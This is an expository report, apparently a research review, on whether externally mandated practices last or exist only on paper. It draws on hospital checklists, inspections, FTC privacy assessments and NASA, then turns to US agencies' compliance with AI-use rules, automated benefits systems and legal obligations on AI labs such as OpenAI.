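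Some practices leave something in place once the initial work is done, such as a recruiter's contacts at a local school. Others take new effort each time, such as lifestyle advice, which a doctor has to find time to give and record with every patient. Equipment and trained teams fall somewhere between the two. A machine eventually needs replacing, and a team draws salaries every year, so its managers have to keep finding it useful. An AI lab that built testing software to win a government contract would still have the software afterwards, but it would have to spend staff time, and perhaps delay a release, each time it tested a new model.

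The British results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction. General practices had reorganised their work to earn the payments, yet the largest recorded falls were in complex checks, which need the most organisation. Ho and colleagues suggest that practices had organised themselves to meet the scheme's reporting requirements, which may not have been the best way to sustain good care. A method built mainly to satisfy a funder has little value to the organisation once the funder stops requiring it, even if it costs little to run.

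## When does a required practice exist only on paper?

An organisation can record a practice that its staff carry out badly or not at all. This seems most likely when the organisation reports on its own compliance, or when outsiders check that a policy exists but not whether anyone follows it. Staff can also continue a practice without recording it, as British doctors probably did with some of their advice after the NHS payments stopped.

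### Surgical checklists in Ontario

A surgical safety checklist is a list of questions that an operating team goes through together before, during and after surgery. The team confirms, for instance, that it has the right patient and the right part of the body. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths fell by almost half after the hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's 19-item version.

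Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, using one three-month period before each hospital introduced the checklist and one after.

| Outcome | Before | After | Relative change |
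|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% | −47% |
| Complications, 2009 study | 11.0% | 7.0% | −36% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% | −1% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. The death rate there was lower to begin with, partly because about 61% of the operations were minor enough not to need a hospital stay. But the relative changes were also much smaller than in the 2009 study. The results for deaths were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as in the 2009 study is very unlikely.

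Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. They typically asked a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to judge whether the team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, said such figures were unlikely to reflect real use, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

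Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was also mandatory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. If full use cuts deaths by 47% and partial use achieves nothing, deaths at a hospital with that record would fall by only 18% (0.39 × 47). On the same assumptions, Ontario's fall of 8% would mean that teams used the checklist properly in fewer than one operation in five. It could also mean that they used it properly and it had little effect. Urbach and colleagues measured patient outcomes but did not observe the operations, so their study can't separate these explanations.

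The Dutch results appear to favour the first. Patients whose teams completed the whole list had much lower odds of dying than patients before the mandate, while patients whose teams completed only part of it did no better. But teams may skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die, and Urbach and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference.

The checklist may also never have been as powerful as the 2009 study suggested. That study compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, without randomisation, and their staff knew that researchers were watching. If reluctant staff had been the problem in Ontario, hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably with more enthusiasm, should have done better than those that waited, but they did not.

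Scotland had a better result. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of the research, describes a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may account for some of the fall. In Ontario, almost every hospital ran some form of education about the checklist, but the province did not require teams to train together. In most of the other studies that found large benefits, hospitals combined the checklist with team training or a broader safety system.

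### Hospitals during inspection weeks

Staff may follow a practice properly only while someone is watching. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors to each hospital without warning every 18 to 36 months to observe its work for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients admitted in those weeks were more likely to survive.

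The researchers used records of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. For each inspection, they compared patients admitted that week with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%.

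The hospitals admitted similar numbers of patients in both periods, so they don't seem to have lowered mortality by turning people away. Because the visits were unannounced, they also had little chance to reschedule their riskiest patients. But the differences are small, and the estimate for teaching hospitals is imprecise. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality there was 0.38 percentage points lower during inspections, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.74.

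Nobody knows what staff did differently. Jena suggested in Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* that they may have been more focused, and Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer. On that interpretation, care returned to normal once the inspectors left. The main comparison can't show how quickly it did, because it averages the weeks before an inspection with the weeks after it.

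If the effect is real, hospitals had learned from accreditation to provide somewhat safer care but did not provide it routinely. An inspector who judged a hospital only by its care during the visit would overestimate its safety for the rest of the year.

### When judges accept a policy as proof

Inspectors can watch people work, but a judge in a discrimination case has to rely on evidence about past events, and an employer can easily produce a written policy. The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman argued that American judges gradually came to treat such policies as evidence of compliance with civil rights law, often without asking whether the policies worked.

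*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It examined whether judges merely mentioned structures such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, treated them as relevant to the outcome, or deferred to them. Judges deferred when they inferred from a structure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate. All three uses became more common over time.

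Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, meaning that organisations help define the law that is supposed to regulate them. Once most large employers had adopted the procedures that personnel specialists recommended, judges began to see them as a normal part of a fair workplace. That made the procedures more useful in court, which gave other employers a reason to adopt them. If judges don't check how a procedure operates, an employer can decouple it from daily work and still get the legal benefit.

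Judges were most likely to defer to an employer's procedures when the plaintiff had little power and when the case turned on something hard to observe directly, such as the employer's motives. A worker without an experienced lawyer may be unable to show that a complaints office routinely sides with managers. The judge must then weigh an unsupported accusation against a detailed procedure.

One objection is that the judges may often have been right to count a grievance procedure in the employer's favour, because an employer with a working procedure probably does discriminate less. Edelman and colleagues studied written opinions, not workplaces, so they couldn't tell how often judges had accepted procedures that didn't work. Judges also mostly decide the questions lawyers raise. If the plaintiff never challenged the procedure, a judge's silence about its quality may reflect the lawyers' choices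 more than the judge's deference.

The kinds of cases that reached judgment may also have changed. Most lawsuits settle, and if employers with bad procedures learned to settle early, the employers who went on to judgment would have had better procedures on average. Judges would then have had more reason to trust those procedures.

Under Supreme Court rulings, having a written policy may not be enough to protect an employer. In 1998 the Court gave employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must have taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee must have unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. In one of the two cases that established the defence, the city of Boca Raton, Florida, lost because it had never distributed its harassment policy to its lifeguards. A court can check whether a policy reached staff much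 more easily than whether they could safely use it.

Edelman's concern is more serious if the structures don't work, and Dobbin and Kalev found little benefit from two of the most common ones. A frontier safety framework required by state law might similarly protect an AI lab if a court accepted the published document as proof that the lab ran its tests.

### Facebook's outside assessors

Outside experts checked Facebook's compliance with a privacy order and still missed a major failure. In 2011 the company agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order, which took effect in August 2012, required a comprehensive privacy programme and an assessment every two years by a qualified, independent third party. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for the assessments.

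PwC (2017) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" from February 2015 to February 2017. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, reported this finding after obtaining a redacted copy of the assessment through a Freedom of Information Act request (EPIC, 2018). By the time of the assessment, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of as many as 87 million users. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected the data, but the app could access it because their friends had.

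Much of the data had left Facebook in 2014, before the period that PwC was assessing. But Facebook learned about the transfer in December 2015, during that period, and it isn't clear whether the company told PwC. If it didn't, PwC couldn't have evaluated Facebook's response, but it could still have tested how Facebook controlled what outside developers did with users' data.

The FTC later alleged that Facebook had generally not screened developers before giving them access to data and had enforced its rules inconsistently, sometimes depending on how much money it made from the developer. A company could still pass an assessment despite such failures. Suppose its listed control is that every developer must accept the privacy rules. An assessor who checks 100 developers and finds 100 acceptances can report that the control works perfectly, even if 20 of those developers are selling the data.

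This was a weakness in the FTC's system as well as in one assessment. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), critics said the agency let companies such as Facebook and Google choose the terms of their own oversight. Terrell McSweeny, then an FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that it was hard to keep outside assessments truly independent. She said the agency needed more resources to examine the information behind them.

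In July 2019 the FTC announced a penalty of $5 billion, equal to about 9% of Facebook's revenue in the previous year, and a stricter order. The new terms addressed several of these weaknesses:

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An outside assessment every two years | Assessors must do their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions |
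| Control over the assessor | Facebook hired an independent third party | The FTC can approve or remove the assessor |
| Reporting inside the company | A privacy programme run by management | The assessor briefs an independent board committee every quarter, without management present |
| Personal responsibility | None of this kind | Mark Zuckerberg and compliance officers must certify compliance, with civil and criminal penalties for false statements |

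The FTC (2019) also prohibited Facebook from misleading the assessor. According to the FTC, only the board committee can remove the compliance officers, so Zuckerberg cannot dismiss one for raising a problem. He also cannot dismiss the committee's members, according to the FTC's fact sheet.

PwC had become more critical before these terms took effect. Its 2019 report found that Facebook had mismanaged employees' required privacy training, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The old order still governed that assessment, but by then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating. PwC may have looked harder because its own work was under scrutiny, or the training may have got worse, or both.

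The FTC approved the 2019 settlement with Facebook by three votes to two. The dissenting commissioners argued that it left the company's incentives to collect data largely intact and let its executives off too lightly. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the 2019 order, and said the independent assessor had found several weaknesses in the privacy programme. Meta rejected the accusations. An assessor who reports serious gaps at least gives the regulator something to act on, though the dispute doesn't prove that users' privacy improved or worsened.

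### NASA between two accidents

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that a seal in a booster rocket had failed and that NASA's safety staff had played almost no part in the decision to launch. It recommended a new safety office, whose head would report directly to NASA's top official and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. President Reagan told NASA to report on how it would carry out the recommendations.

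NASA redesigned the boosters, opened the safety office, and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. Over the next 14 years it completed 87 missions without losing a shuttle. In February 2003, Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had not met the intent of the earlier recommendation. The safety office existed, but its head lacked direct authority over safety staff at NASA's centres, who still got much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. An AI lab's testing team would be in a similar position if the executives responsible for launching a product controlled the team's budget.

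This independence was missing from the start, so it hadn't exactly lapsed. But NASA's willingness to treat unexpected damage as a danger did weaken over time. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to hit it. Yet foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had suitable pictures, and the shuttles had always returned. Managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off in October 2002, they ordered an analysis, but before it was due they let two more flights go ahead, the second of which was Columbia's last.

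During that flight, engineers tried several times to get pictures of the damaged wing, but managers did not follow up. Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly. This time they were effectively expected to prove that it was unsafe, without the pictures that might have helped them. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but did little to challenge the managers' conclusions.

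The Board gave several reasons for the decline. The shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade and had cut its workforce. An outside review in 1995 had described the shuttle as mature and reliable, which made safety checks look like an easy saving. NASA's leaders had also committed to finishing a major part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

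The long run of successful flights made matters worse, because it seemed much stronger evidence of safety than it was. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 42% chance of completing 87 in a row without a disaster (0.99⁸⁷). Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger launch, called the broader pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a small departure from the rules, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

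The Board investigated with hindsight. NASA's managers dealt with thousands of possible hazards, and an investigator who already knows which one mattered can easily make it look obvious. NASA had also made real improvements after Challenger. The redesigned booster joints did not cause another accident, even though the organisation around them had deteriorated. Like the textile companies' new machines, the joints lasted without anyone having to defend them at each meeting, whereas a safety office that can stop a launch needs that support every time.

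### What keeps compliance real

Random inspections provide some of the best evidence that outside checks can change what an organisation does. The effects of most workplace inspections are hard to measure because inspectors often arrive after an accident or complaint, when injuries would probably fall anyway. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar, uninspected ones.

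Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales or business survival.

The researchers used insurance claims because inspectors often demand more complete injury records, so reported injuries can rise even as a workplace becomes safer. Levine notes that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after federal officials fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

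The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the full list from which the agency had drawn its sample. They had to find comparison businesses themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate when it reviewed it. The department also noted that injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference.

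A larger study by the same researchers used a lottery in which federal officials chose some of the country's most hazardous workplaces for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, covers 13,251 of these workplaces. Selection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the following three years, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

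That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because officials inspected only about 80% of the workplaces they had selected and later inspected 24% of those they hadn't. The lottery raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3% by 0.56 gives a rough corrected effect of 5.4%, although the timing of the later inspections makes the true figure uncertain. In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented on that estimate.

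Several things could explain why one inspection might affect a factory for years when hospital inspections seem to change care for only a week. Levine suggests that inspectors may have made employers fix specific violations, given them useful information or made them more aware of safety. It may also matter that a machine guard stays in place after the inspector leaves, while a doctor has to pay attention to every new patient. Employers may also have expected the inspector to return. The studies don't separate these explanations or show which safety practices the employers kept.

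Inspections also affect whether companies keep voluntary promises. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies that had publicly committed to this self-policing improved their compliance. It covers industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

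Companies were more likely to follow through on a commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, and if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. These findings are compatible. A company that volunteers may have managers who want to improve, and regular inspections help those managers justify the expense. Monitoring competitors makes it harder for them to gain an advantage by cutting corners. A company that commits only after a regulator threatens it may mainly want the threat to go away.

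The threat itself may not cause the weaker follow-through. Regulators probably threaten companies they already distrust, and those companies might have followed through poorly even without a threat. Short and Toffel found that companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Courts and regulators impose their strictest mandates on organisations with such records, and these are the organisations whose own reports of success they have the least reason to accept.

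## Have public agencies kept to rules on their own use of AI?

US federal agencies have followed the rules on their own use of AI slowly and incompletely, but the main rules have outlasted two changes of president. Courts have permanently stopped some harmful automated systems, although agencies have sometimes made similar mistakes elsewhere.

### What the rules require

| Year | Source | Main duties |
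|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Executive order, Trump | Agencies with regulatory powers publish plans for regulating AI |
| 2020 | AI in Government Act | The White House budget office issues guidance on using AI, and agencies publish plans to follow it |
| 2020 | Executive order, Trump | Agencies follow nine principles and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses |
| 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | The inventory becomes a duty under statute |
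| 2023–24 | Executive order and memorandum, Biden | Agencies appoint chief AI officers, and test and monitor AI that affects rights or safety |
| 2025 | Memorandum, Trump | Replaces the 2024 memorandum but keeps most of its duties |

These mandates come from outside each agency but from within the same government, and the penalties are weak. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) doesn't fine agencies that ignore its instructions. Its current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an agency's untested AI system would have to sue under some other law.

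### The Stanford audit

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined what agencies had done by November 2022 to implement the 2019 order, the 2020 order and the AI in Government Act. They divided the three texts into 45 duties, such as publishing a report within 90 days, and searched public records for evidence that officials had carried out each one. Where a duty was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

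| Source of the duties | Verified as done | Unclear | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| 2020 order | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 duties | 27% | 58% | 16% |

The figures above are from the paper's main text. The abstract gives only "fewer than 40 percent", and two column headings in the paper's table seem to be swapped.

The government complied least with the statute, missing all four of its deadlines. OMB, for example, should have issued guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. It still hadn't done so by April 2022, when agencies were due to publish plans for following the guidance, so they missed their deadline too.

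Officials may have carried out some of the unclear duties without announcing it. The inventories are a better test because agencies had to publish them. Of 220 agencies that might have had to publish one, 168 had not. Many of those may have had no AI to list, so the researchers looked separately at 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using or experimenting with AI. Of these, 23 (47%) had no inventory.

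Some agencies that did publish lists of their AI systems left systems out. Customs and Border Protection did not list a facial recognition system that had its own public website. Only five of 41 agencies had published a plan for regulating AI, and the Energy Department had written "None" in every section of its plan.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of technical staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. The 2019 order didn't make clear which agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked a member of the committee responsible, they got no answer. Trump signed the 2020 order a month after losing the election, and the researchers also suggest that agencies may have put less effort into orders they expected to be short-lived.

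After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. The publicity probably helped, though some agencies may have been about to publish anyway.

### What government auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which could question officials as well as search public records, reviewed 23 large civilian agencies for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Ten had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. This is a better record than Lawrence and colleagues found, but GAO checked only some duties, and these agencies had more staff and money than most.

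Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information about each use. Two listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations, and progress was slow. By May 2024 OMB had issued most of the missing guidance, more than two years late. The Department of Homeland Security responded with a newer inventory, but GAO found gaps in that one too.

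By January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, but gave little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools worked.

Among the agencies GAO has examined closely, the Small Business Administration took longest to publish an inventory of its AI uses. It had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but it didn't publish its first inventory until March 2026. Its officials told GAO that they couldn't determine why it hadn't published earlier ones, because they lacked records and the staff responsible had changed. Lawrence and colleagues list the agency among the eight that responded to their audit, presumably with an explanation instead of an inventory.

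### What survived the change of president

President Biden's 2023 order contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, according to GAO. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and OMB replaced the accompanying memorandum on 3 April.

| Duty or office | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Yearly public inventory | Kept |
| Public plans for complying with OMB's guidance | Kept, with updates every two years until 2036 |
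| Chief AI officers and governance boards | Kept, but officers now have more responsibility for promoting AI |
| Testing and monitoring of risky systems | Kept, with a new deadline and one risk category instead of two |
| Human review and appeals for people affected | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Dropped as a general requirement |
| Letting people opt out of AI decisions where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilot projects |

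Statutes protected the inventories and compliance plans, and a president can't revoke a statute. The chief AI officers and most of the testing rules had no such protection, but the new administration chose to keep them. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, noted that the new memorandum closely followed Biden's. It also quoted a White House fact sheet that described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose job includes promoting AI may find it harder to tell colleagues to switch off a popular system.

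This was an easier test of durability than it first appears, because a similar mandate replaced the old one within eleven weeks and agencies did not have to continue the practices voluntarily. The change does show that a rule can become less urgent while remaining in force. Biden's memorandum required agencies to test and monitor their riskiest systems by December 2024 or stop using them, unless they got an extension or a waiver. The new memorandum moved the deadline to 3 April 2026, which gave agencies that were already late another 16 months.

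The agencies also lost many of the people who might have defended the practices. DefenseScoop (2026), citing a GAO review, reported that total staff at 22 agencies fell by more than 11% in 2025, though AI staff may have left at a higher or lower rate. At the Small Business Administration, the chief information officer's post changed hands several times in early 2025. In March 2025 the agency paused its remaining AI uses to check them against the new president's orders, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The pause was still in force in April 2026, apart from seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

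The Defense Department, which doesn't have to inventory individual uses of AI, has kept its responsible-AI programme but placed its leaders lower in the hierarchy. The programme began with ethical principles adopted in 2020, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. Until August 2025, the department's chief AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-in-command. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026).

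In January 2026 the department adopted a strategy that put speed first and redefined responsible AI to include using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GAO found that the programme lacked clear roles for the group meant to resolve problems and had not met its staffing needs.

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in their inventories for 2025, 70% more than in 2024. Most of the increase probably reflects wider use of AI, but better reporting would also raise the count.

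### The April 2026 deadline

The 2025 memorandum applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it.

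For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April 2026 about their progress.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact system |
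| NASA | Claimed its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one system; gave no information about appeals for two others |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; another had not met all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified two systems as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

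The rule seems to have affected some decisions. NASA removed systems that didn't meet the requirements, and the Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any that fell short. Most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves, though, and a completed field in an inventory doesn't show whether anyone properly tested, for example, the Veterans Affairs tools that help doctors examine colonoscopy results.

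The five departments' silence is harder to interpret, because they may have done the work without publishing it. Homeland Security had also been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But the departments had a year's notice, and the earlier memorandum had set out similar duties a year before that. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and identify them by their faces. An error in that app could do much more harm than one in the Labor Department's only high-impact system, which removes personal information from documents.

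Agencies made little use of waivers. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it every year. FedScoop found one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The officer had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work, though the department didn't classify the tool as high-impact.

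A low number of waivers is less reassuring because agencies have easier ways to avoid the rules. An agency can decide that a system isn't high-impact, or run it as a pilot of limited scale and duration, which is exempt from the minimum practices. Both exceptions have sensible uses. For example, the systems that the Energy Department reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products, which are general office assistants and may never be the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But each agency classifies its own systems, and it has a reason to choose the classification that means less work. Outsiders therefore need to examine reclassifications and pilots as well as waivers.

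### Idaho, Michigan and Australia

Courts can do more than OMB to stop an agency from using a harmful system. In three well-known cases, the agencies used fairly simple formulas or rules rather than modern AI, but people had the same difficulty challenging a decision that a computer had made or shaped.

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When the state cut some people's budgets, it at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated people's right to due process. The state had discarded many records because of errors and built the formula from the small set that remained.

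In a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new system with input from the people affected and to protect their budgets in the meantime. More than five years later, the two sides were still in court over the replacement. The case shows that a judge can block a bad practice for a long time, but it doesn't yet show whether Idaho would keep testing a better formula without one.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 that accused people of fraud, often without human review. The agency demanded repayment and added penalties of up to four times the amount. It later re-examined more than 22,000 of these cases and found that about 93% of the accusations were wrong.

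The agency stopped relying on the computer alone in 2015. In a 2017 federal court settlement, it agreed to involve people in fraud decisions and to review past cases. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million.

In another lawsuit, claimants alleged that during the pandemic the agency had approved their benefits, later demanded the money back, and begun collecting before they could finish an appeal. The state settled for $55 million in 2024. A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and the pandemic had overwhelmed unemployment offices across the country. Still, the claimants' main complaint was that the agency took money before people had a fair chance to respond, as it had with MiDAS, which suggests it may not have fully learned from that case.

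Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a calculation to identify people whom the government had supposedly overpaid in benefits. It divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Their income for the year was A$19,500, so the calculation treated them as having earned A$750 every fortnight, even when they had earned nothing. The government then told them to repay benefits to which they had been entitled, unless they could prove the estimate wrong.

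The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on it was unlawful. It later agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, recommended clearer law on automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted the commission's recommendations fully or in principle.

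In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported on a different automated system, which penalised job-seekers for not meeting their obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments, but the agencies had not built that step into the process. Between April 2022 and July 2024 they cancelled the payments of 964 people without it. Most of that period came before or soon after the royal commission's report, so the Ombudsman's findings are not a fair test of the commission's recommendations. But the cancellations began more than two years after the Federal Court case. The government had stopped using the averaging calculation but had not learned to check whether its other automated decisions were lawful.

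## What have laws and government agreements changed inside AI labs so far?

Laws and government agreements have mostly turned things that AI labs already did into legal duties. The clearest additions are an extra OpenAI director who serves only its nonprofit and some incident reports to governments. None of the mandates has ended, so nobody can yet test whether the changes will last.

| Measure | Main duties | Who checks | What a lab risks | When it ends |
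|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware (October 2025) | Keep the nonprofit in control, keep a safety committee, give notice of major changes | The two attorneys general | A lawsuit | California's ends only if both sides agree |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | The attorney general and the state's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation | On repeal |
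| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines based on worldwide sales | On repeal |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Set up internal safety teams, outside auditors and an oversight committee | The oversight committee | No legal penalty | Companies can stop at any time |
| US reporting demand (October 2026) | Tell the government about security incidents and fix them | The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force | No penalty announced | When the administration drops it |

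### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a business to raise money. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a Delaware charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity, and California's protects charitable assets in that state.

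After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public interest as well as its shareholders. Delaware's Kathy Jennings then dropped any objection in return for a list of commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI on similar terms.

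The OpenAI memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025) is the closest any AI lab has come to a consent decree. OpenAI accepted detailed obligations to avoid a conflict with the government, and a San Francisco court settles any disputes. But no judge approved the terms, no monitor reports on compliance, and OpenAI has no equivalent of the 95% standard that police departments had to meet. In these respects, it more closely resembles the agreements that 20 police agencies signed without a judge's involvement.

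The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director.

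| Term | Before October 2025 | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit controls the business | Already did | Still does |
| The safety committee can delay or halt a release | Already could | Two formal requests for delay, dates unknown |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | New | Appointed in September 2026 |
| Regular meetings with California officials, and notice of major changes | New | California accuses OpenAI of withholding information |
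| A yearly public report on progress towards the mission | New | First report due around the end of October 2026 |

The safety committee's powers date from September 2024, more than a year before the agreements, and the memorandum describes its right to approve safety decisions as "consistent with current practice". The committee therefore does not count as a new practice.

However, a mandate can save an existing practice that would otherwise have ended. If a settlement forces a city to keep a police complaints office it planned to close, a before-and-after comparison will show no change, even though the settlement saved the office. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, so the attorneys general deserve some credit for preserving it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, says the safeguards are still notably weaker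 than those in OpenAI's original structure.

### Does the safety committee affect decisions?

The best evidence that the committee delays models comes from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He also said nobody had pushed back.

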